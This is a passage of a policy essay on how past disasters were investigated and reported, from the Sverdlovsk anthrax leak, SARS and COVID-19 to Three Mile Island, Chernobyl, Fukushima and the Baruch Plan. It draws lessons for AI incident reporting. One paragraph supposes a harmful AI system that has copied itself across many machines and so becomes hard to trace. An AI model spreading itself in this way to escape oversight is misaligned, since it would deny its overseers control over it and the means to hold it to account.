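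A Russian official had also objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill close to the site than farther away. But a cloud widens as it travels, so it covers more people as it thins. In the team's model, the dose along the centre of the plume fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 km, while the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four.

### How much escaped, and for what purpose

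The paper established where the anthrax came from, but not what the compound had been doing with it. The amount that escaped was one clue. A tiny amount might have come from vaccine research, which the treaty allowed, while a large amount suggested that the compound was making a weapon.

To estimate the amount, the researchers worked backwards from a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind, where about 2 percent of the workforce had died. They started from an American military estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. Experiments on 1,236 monkeys suggested how widely susceptibility varies, and on that basis about nine spores would kill 2 percent. According to the plume model, a worker there would have inhaled about 2.25 of every billion spores released, so

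release ≈ 9 ÷ (2.25 × 10⁻⁹) = 4 × 10⁹ spores

That many spores weigh a few milligrams. When the team used a different monkey study and assumed everyone was equally susceptible, they got a figure 150 times larger, nearly a gram.

American weapons experts thought this estimate was absurdly low. William Patrick, who had researched biological weapons for decades at Fort Detrick in Maryland, said that he and others "hooted" at it, and intelligence analysts believed that pounds had escaped. The calculation is fragile because it extrapolates from monkeys that got large doses to people who inhaled a handful of spores, but the conclusion about where the spores came from doesn't depend on it.

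Better evidence about the purpose came from Ken Alibek, a defector who had been second in command of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet weapons programme. He said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He added that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 1994 paper. About 1 to 2 percent of workers at the ceramics factory that housed the pipe workshop caught anthrax, and the same rate across the whole city would mean 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

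### Investigating a government that denies an accident

The KGB took the hospital files, but other evidence survived. Families remembered where their relatives had worked, and other countries had copies of the weather reports. When the Russian government later needed to know whom to compensate, it got the list of victims from the KGB's own records. Someone investigating a denied accident should look for records that people kept for unrelated reasons, since nobody had a motive to falsify them.

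Anthrax was unusually easy to trace in this way because it doesn't spread between people, so nearly every case showed where the cloud had passed. A harmful AI system might leave traces on victims' computers or in the records of companies that rented it computing power. But a system that had copied itself across many machines would be harder to trace to its source, and many digital records disappear within weeks unless someone decides to keep them.

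Official access was less useful than it looked because Soviet officials chose which doctors and documents the Americans saw, both in Moscow in 1986 and during the 1988 tour. Meselson left more sympathetic to the Soviet account. An earlier plan to visit Sverdlovsk collapsed because Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. A right to investigate has to be in place beforehand to survive an unrelated dispute like this.

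Meselson suspects that the lie began with the people at Compound 19, since a commander who has just killed dozens of citizens has good reason to blame the deaths on bad meat when he reports to his superiors. He has no direct proof, but his suspicion is a sensible warning against assuming that a national government knows the truth when it repeats a false story. Players in the RAND exercises wanted a private channel between leaders with Beijing, but it would only pass on what each leader had heard.

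The American agencies were right about the main point, but some of their supporting evidence was wrong. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA found it suspicious that soldiers had handled the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues found that the military had taken little or no part in the medical response.

The Soviet programme continued after the accident, and anthrax production moved to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits. Western experts saw several civilian sites, but Russia never let them into the military ones.

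Russia's defence ministry also went back to denying responsibility. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that sabotage was the most likely explanation and that nobody at the base had fallen ill. However, five people on the compensation list had lived in Compound 19. Yevstigneyev conceded that workers there had once copied American bombs, but said this was purely for defence. The CIA gave the same explanation for its copy of a Soviet bomb.

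### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. When doctors diagnosed the first victim, a photo editor in Florida, the health secretary suggested he might have caught anthrax by drinking from a stream.

A second wrong assumption, that a sealed envelope was unlikely to endanger postal workers, did more harm. After a Senate aide opened one of the letters on 15 October, officials quickly tested and treated people who worked nearby, but they kept Washington's main sorting centre open for another six days, and two of its workers died.

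The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. Patrick and Barton state this as fact. But Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax had come from.

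Congress acted long before the FBI named a suspect. Since 1997, American laboratories had been required to register before sending each other certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, but they could keep them without registering. A law passed in October 2001 made it a crime to possess such material without a peaceful reason. Another, in June 2002, required everyone who held a select agent to register, secure it and pass an FBI background check. The attack had reached Congress itself, which helped these laws pass quickly.

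The rules were poorly suited to preventing the crime the FBI described. Ivins had official permission to work with anthrax, and a check designed to find convicted criminals and people linked to terrorism would have cleared him. The government did not add continuing checks on the reliability of people who handle the most dangerous agents until 2012. By then, biodefence spending had greatly increased the number of laboratories and people working with these agents. If the attacker was an insider, this growth also increased the number of people in a position to carry out another attack.

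In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the head of NIH, complaining that grants for research on a few likely weapons, such as anthrax and plague, had risen about fifteenfold since 2001 while grants for other bacteria had fallen. NIH's leaders replied that most of the biodefence money was new and hadn't come out of other research. Even so, an attack that killed five people shaped years of spending, although tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Some of the investment, such as better vaccine factories and hospital laboratories, was useful against natural diseases too.

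### SARS and the duty to notify

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first reported it to the World Health Organization in February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad, and officials in Beijing continued to hide cases. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. China then dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. By the time the outbreak ended in July, about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

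China had broken no international rule by staying silent, because the International Health Regulations of the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995, and SARS prompted them to adopt new regulations in May 2005.

The new rules apply to events of any origin, including accidents and attacks. When a national authority learns of a worrying event, it has 48 hours to assess it using four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that others will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS.

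Sverdlovsk would have qualified easily, because dozens of deaths from inhaled anthrax are both serious and unusual. It wouldn't have mattered that the disease was unlikely to cross a border. Anthrax was confirmed on 11 April, so Moscow would have had until about 14 April to tell WHO. In fact, the outside world heard the first rumours six months later.

The regulations also deal with governments that keep quiet. WHO may act on news reports or tips from doctors without waiting for an official announcement, which was probably the most important change. If WHO asks a government about such a report, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. But WHO can't enter a country without permission, and there are no penalties for breaking the rules.

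### What the rules did in 2020

On 27 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan reported several patients with an unusual pneumonia to the local authorities. If the 48 hours allowed for assessment and the 24 hours for notification are counted from that report, China should have notified WHO by 30 December. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and got an official reply on 3 January, after the deadline for a first response.

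That delay was short, but the delays in disclosing what the notice left out were worse. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before anyone published its genome on 11 January, and officials didn't confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. By then, Wuhan police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about it. A deadline for the first report does little good if the government can withhold the most alarming facts.

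WHO was slow too. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and couldn't agree, so WHO didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 other countries. An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, former leaders of Liberia and New Zealand, reported in May 2021 that WHO could have declared one on 22 January. The panel was harsher about the weeks after the declaration, and described February 2020 as a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen.

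The 2005 regulations therefore did much more to raise the alarm than to make anyone respond. A similar duty to report AI incidents would have the same weakness. The developer would also often know about an incident well before any government did, so a deadline that bound only governments might start far too late.

Countries also have reasons not to report outbreaks. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations say that such restrictions should rest on scientific evidence and disrupt travel no more than necessary, but nobody enforces this rule.

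In 2024 governments amended the regulations and added a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency". Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that the United States rejected the amendments and left the organisation on 22 January 2026.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. It covers preventing outbreaks, sharing technology and distributing medical supplies. It isn't in force because countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and 60 of them must then ratify it.

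The annex is meant to settle an old grievance over access to vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratories, because companies elsewhere could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 governments agreed that vaccine makers using such flu samples would promise some of their products in return. The new agreement would extend this idea to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO quick access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests they produced, and would donate at least half of that.

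The negotiators can't agree on how binding the exchange should be. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want researchers and companies to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody can collect a share of the vaccines from a company that can't be identified. Both sides can point to COVID-19. Moderna designed its vaccine within days because the genome was freely available, and rich countries then bought most of the early doses.

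Registering users wouldn't necessarily slow them down much, since opening a database account takes minutes. The contracts that come with registration are harder, because a company may hesitate to promise a fifth of a product that doesn't exist yet. In September, negotiators were still discussing which germs count as having "pandemic potential" and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own system, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries.

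Countries have already missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they then asked for up to another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" on both halves of the exchange and three more rounds planned between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

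SARS killed fewer than a thousand people and led to a finished treaty in two years, while COVID-19 killed millions and has not yet produced one in force. The outcome clearly depends on more than the size of the disaster. In 2003 a draft already existed, and it mostly called for governments to share information. The annex calls for companies to supply goods and for governments to make enforceable promises about who gets them, all after the largest funder has left.

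### COVID-19's origin and laboratory safety

Nobody has established how the pandemic started. In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisory group on the virus's origins reported that most of the available evidence suggested it had passed from animals to people, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied information the group had asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at Wuhan's laboratories. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The CIA shifted towards favouring a laboratory origin in January 2025, but didn't claim to have proof.

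Mapping early cases, the method that worked in Sverdlovsk, is much less informative about the origin of COVID-19. Many of the first known patients had links to a seafood and live-animal market in Wuhan, but because the virus spread between people, a map could show where it first spread widely rather than where it first infected someone. Patrick and Barton write that a maximum-security laboratory stood only blocks from the market, but they seem to confuse two institutions. The building near the market belonged to the city's disease control centre, while the Wuhan Institute of Virology's maximum-containment laboratory is on the outskirts, about 30 km away.

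Governments didn't need to settle the question to make laboratories safer. SARS had already escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic was over, and the mother of an infected Beijing researcher died. Yet laboratories that handle dangerous germs still have no binding international standard, and no international body inspects them routinely, apart from WHO's visits to the two that keep smallpox. In 2024 WHO's members passed a non-binding resolution encouraging countries to improve laboratory safety. The new American limits on gain-of-function research are stricter but mostly restrict which experiments can get federal money.

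An international standard would also depend on people reporting small mistakes. In September 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, working alone on a vaccine for the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya, pricked her finger with a needle. A few days later she woke with a fever and spots on her skin, and she reported the accident only after doctors diagnosed the infection.

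## Nuclear power accidents and international notification

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could leave the fuel uncovered. The company didn't pass his warning on to the other plants that used its reactors, including Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

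### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which was running at almost full power. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the cooling water, as the Davis-Besse operators had. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

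Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, declared an emergency shortly before 7 am and called the state authorities. It also phoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but reached an answering service, so the office learned of the accident only when it opened at about 7.45. A local radio station noticed police and fire crews mobilising and phoned the plant, where the switchboard put the call through to the control room. The mayor of Harrisburg, the state capital about ten miles away, heard the news from a radio station in Boston.

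Two days later a coincidence nearly led to a general evacuation order. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a feared gas leak would produce 1,200 millirem an hour at ground level when they heard that someone at the plant had measured exactly 1,200. They took this as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate everyone within ten miles. But the reading came from a helicopter directly above the plant's chimney, where radiation was much higher than on the ground. Governor Richard Thornburgh didn't order a general evacuation, though he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area anyway.

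President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-person commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. In October 1979 it concluded that the equipment failures alone would have caused only a minor incident, and that the operators' mistakes had made it serious. But it also blamed poor training, a confusing control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It thought the NRC had come to confuse following rules with being safe. The political scientist Joseph Rees later sorted most of the commission's recommendations into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience and professionalism.

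The commission expected the radiation to cause so few cancers, if any, that nobody would be able to detect them. Three Mile Island was therefore a warning shot, and it led to quick changes. The NRC installed direct telephone lines to control rooms and issued no new operating licences until February 1980. New rules required the company running a plant, which would be the first to know about an accident, to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and the NRC within an hour. But these deadlines run from the declaration, and Metropolitan Edison had taken nearly three hours to declare an emergency.

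### How the industry came to inspect itself

The Kemeny Commission also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes how each utility had kept to itself before the accident, and how executives realised afterwards that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin the business for all of them.

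Devanney, who blogs in favour of nuclear power, argues that the cause was insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner had to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country caused more damage than the first layer of insurance covered. That gave owners a direct interest in each other's safety, but in 1979 the contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor, far less than a plant was worth. Owners probably acted more out of fear that another accident would turn the public and the government against nuclear power.

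The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It described inspection teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for a single inspection. The teams visit each site for two weeks every two years. INPO then shares useful lessons with every plant without naming the site they came from. Babcock & Wilcox failed to share such lessons with other plants in 1978.

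Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, covers damage to their own plants and charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to prove that it had found equally good oversight, and would probably lose its insurance. As of 2011, none had tried.

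INPO also needed the government, as its best-known success shows. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough about the problems until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years, but it worked once the plant needed the NRC's approval to reopen.

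The Deepwater Horizon commission gives an example of self-policing without that support. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

American plants became safer after 1979. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and workers received less radiation. But NRC rules had also become stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Neither the NRC nor INPO prevented a serious near miss at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than 1 cm thick to hold in the pressure.

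INPO keeps its grades secret so that staff will speak openly to inspectors. In the mid-1980s, a review commissioned by the industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. The utilities accepted its other recommendations but not that one. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid, but it also means the public can't check whether inspectors are too lenient with the companies that pay them.

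Rees calls this system "communitarian regulation", and it suited an industry of regional utilities that rarely competed for customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, so they would have more reason to keep a rival's inspectors out.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The Soviet Union had no radio reporters like those at Three Mile Island, and it kept the accident at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, secret until other countries detected the fallout.

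| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986, 1.23 am | A reactor explodes during a safety test |
| 27 April, afternoon | Officials evacuate nearly 50,000 people from the neighbouring town of Pripyat |
| 28 April, morning | A worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away |
| 28 April, afternoon | Swedish officials trace the fallout to the Soviet Union and ask Moscow, which denies knowing of an accident |
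| 28 April, 9 pm | Soviet television announces the accident in a few sentences |
| 14 May | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposes an international system of early warning |
| 21 July to 15 August | Government experts meeting in Vienna draft two conventions |
| 25 to 29 August | Soviet scientists explain the accident to foreign experts in Vienna |
| 26 September | Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopt both conventions |

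Forsmark's managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent hundreds of workers away. But other Swedish stations were also measuring high radiation levels. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had come from the south-east. Weather records also helped to solve the Sverdlovsk case, but only 13 years later. The Swedes had an answer within a day because their instruments were already running and the fallout contained evidence of its source.

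Moscow announced the accident almost 68 hours after the explosion. The delay mattered because iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, work best before exposure or within a few hours of it. Polish scientists detected the fallout on 28 April and learned its cause from foreign radio. Poland began handing out iodine the next day and eventually gave it to more than 10 million children. An earlier warning would have let Poland start before the cloud arrived.

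According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), that treaty came into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. The text, which is reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), leaves some large gaps:

| | What the treaty requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
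| Which accidents? | Releases from reactors, fuel and waste sites, transport, isotopes and some spacecraft, if they could cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Accidents that harm only the country where they happen, and accidents with nuclear weapons |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | A deadline in hours |
| Who must be told? | The IAEA and any state that may be affected | The public |
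| What information? | Time, place and type of accident, then its likely cause, the size and content of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps | Any duty to collect facts the state doesn't have |
| What if states disagree? | Talks, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice | Penalties, and any binding procedure for states that opt out of those last two |

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents whose fallout reaches or may reach another country, but the government responsible decides whether an accident meets this test. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, but the fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, which hid the accident for three decades. A government could probably hide a similar accident today without breaching the treaty. States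 may voluntarily report accidents that the treaty doesn't cover, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report accidents involving their nuclear weapons.

Detection by other countries doesn't force a government to admit an accident. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe picked up traces of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists combined the measurements with weather data and concluded that the ruthenium had most likely come from Mayak, a Russian nuclear site. Russia denied it, and no country reported an accident. The levels outside Russia were harmless, so Russia could argue that the notification treaty did not apply even if the scientists were right.

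The second treaty of September 1986, on assistance, lets a country ask others for experts and equipment after a nuclear accident. Those countries can refuse, and the country that receives help stays in charge of it on its own territory. The treaty came into force in February 1987.

International measures to prevent accidents took longer. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow, with peer reviews modelled on INPO's. But it lacks much of INPO's power, because no world regulator can close a plant that ignores the association's advice. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Its members must separate the regulators of civil nuclear power stations from the bodies that promote nuclear power. They also send each other safety reports and discuss them every three years, but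 the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

### The event scale

After Chernobyl, governments also wanted a simple way to tell the public how serious an accident was. In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly richer countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale. It has seven levels, plus a zero for events with no safety significance:

| Level | Name | Radioactive release, as the equivalent in iodine-131 | Example |
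|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels | Chernobyl |
| 6 | Serious accident | Thousands to tens of thousands | Mayak, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Hundreds to thousands | Three Mile Island |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Below the scale's release thresholds | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
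| 2 | Incident | Below the thresholds | Forsmark, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Below the thresholds | A minor breach of a plant's operating limits |

Officials consider the size of the release, harm to people, damage inside the plant and how many layers of protection failed, then use whichever gives the highest level. Three Mile Island is a 5 because its core melted, even though little radioactive iodine escaped. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

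The country where the event happens rates it. Participating countries agree to tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but this is voluntary. The IAEA warns against using the ratings to decide on emergency measures or to compare countries' safety.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power supply. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. The plant's operator had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. More than 150,000 people eventually left their homes.

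Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), rated the accident a provisional 4 on 12 March, although the head of the French regulator was calling it a 6 by 15 March. NISA raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. By then it estimated that the plant had released 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. The scale multiplies caesium-137 by 40 because it does harm for much longer, which gives

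130,000 + (40 × 6,100) = 374,000 terabecquerels

This was around ten times what a level 7 rating requires. For more than three weeks, Fukushima's official rating had been no higher than Three Mile Island's. NISA had a partial excuse, because damage inside a plant can justify a 5 at most, and a higher rating requires an estimate of the release. But a scale that requires a month of measurements is of little use for telling people how worried to be during the first week.

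Others complained that a 7 made Fukushima look as bad as Chernobyl, which had released about 14 times as much by the same measure. The top level has no upper limit, so it can't show the difference. Later in 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended scale like those for earthquakes, with

M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent. With the estimates above, Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 6.9. This would separate the two accidents, though it would still depend on someone estimating R quickly and honestly.

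Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima accident. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant. One regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but NISA hadn't made the company act. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company didn't give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

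In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". This is less convincing than the rest of the report, because another Japanese company, under the same regulator, had built its Onagawa plant higher above the sea, and that plant survived the same tsunami despite being closer to the earthquake.

Japan had long been a member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires nuclear regulators to be separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. In 2007 an IAEA team judged Japan's regulator, NISA, to be effectively independent, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer. The team was wrong, probably because a regulator's formal powers are easier to examine than its willingness to use them. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the industry ministry.

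### Why agreement came quickly in 1986

Three conditions help to explain how governments agreed on two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. The fallout harmed other countries, those countries could measure it themselves, and the main promise they asked for was easy to keep. A government needed only a telephone line that someone always answered and a willingness to use it. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the accident, which gave the experts a starting point.

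| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Harm crossed borders | Yes, much of Europe restricted food or milk | Barely, since most of the fallout went into the Pacific |
| Others could measure it | Yes, within two days | Yes, with aircraft and monitoring stations around the world |
| The new promises were cheap | Yes, mainly to report accidents | No, they involved inspections and safety upgrades |

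The first condition created the demand for a treaty. After Chernobyl, British authorities restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012, so even distant governments had reason to want warning next time. Fukushima gave other countries much less reason to complain, but South Korea protested that it had received no proper warning when TEPCO pumped more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea in April 2011. Japan's government later admitted that it had informed its neighbours poorly.

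Because other countries could measure the fallout, Moscow could no longer hide the accident and lost little by promising to report the next one. Japan could not have hidden the Fukushima accident either, and it told the IAEA about the emergency on the first day. It was slower to inform its own citizens. A government computer system predicted where the fallout would go, but officials didn't publish the results until 23 March. By then, some evacuees from the town of Namie had spent days in an area that the plume had crossed. A failure inside an AI company's own computers would leave nothing for a foreign monitoring station to detect, so a promise to report it would be much harder to check.

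Cost is the condition that clearly failed after Fukushima. In June 2011 IAEA head Yukiya Amano proposed that international experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Members endorsed an action plan that September, as quickly as they had acted in 1986, but the plan left the reviews voluntary. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, note that the global trend towards building more reactors continued after the accident, which gave many governments an interest in keeping the rules affordable.

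Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to upgrade older plants to limit long-term contamination. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. Fukushima is an imperfect test of the three conditions, because a treaty on notification already existed and governments were negotiating over something harder to agree on. But the Convention on Nuclear Safety itself fits the same pattern. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders and other countries had measured it, but governments still took eight years to agree on rules for running their own plants, and they accepted no inspectors.

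## Controlling nuclear weapons after 1945

In 1994, governments refused to let international inspectors enforce safety rules at their nuclear power stations. Almost half a century earlier, the United States had proposed a far more intrusive international body, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. That proposal failed within a year. The agreements that nuclear rivals did reach were much more limited, and the early ones required neither side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

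### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They finished their proposal, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in less than eight weeks.

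Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to design an inspection system and gave up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains that making nuclear fuel and making bombs involve the same work for much of the way, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would also have to question staff and keep track of scientists. Good people wouldn't want such a job, and inspectors who knew less than the operators couldn't recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Countries that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

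The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the uranium and thorium, run all the dangerous plants and do any research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use small reactors and radioactive materials for research and medicine, under licence. This would have made inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory.

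The plan relied on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. It also relied on the mistaken belief that people could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made two important changes. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he demanded that violators be punished without any country being able to veto the punishment. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate.

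The veto became the most public point of disagreement, though it made little practical difference. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. But the Soviet Union was badly outnumbered at the UN and valued its veto, so Baruch had started a dispute by demanding a major Soviet concession that would bring the United States little benefit.

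Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, he wanted governments to consider ways of enforcing the ban only after it was in place.

### Who gives up what first

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A promise by every country not to make or use atomic bombs |
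| When the US gives up its bombs | Once the control system works, with no date set | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who enforces the rules | The Authority, with punishments no country can veto | Each country under its own laws, and a UN committee subject to the veto |
| If the deal collapses halfway | The US has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The US has no bombs and can't tell whether Moscow is building any |

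The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to take the first large risk. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

The American drafters carefully considered the risk to their own country. Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets the United States would have to reveal during negotiations might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The consultants added that American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the country would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down. This was meant to reassure Congress, but Soviet officials could read it too.

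Splitting the exchange into small, equal steps wouldn't have solved the problem, because the United States could restart a bomb factory if the deal failed, but the Soviet Union couldn't make the locations of its mines secret again.

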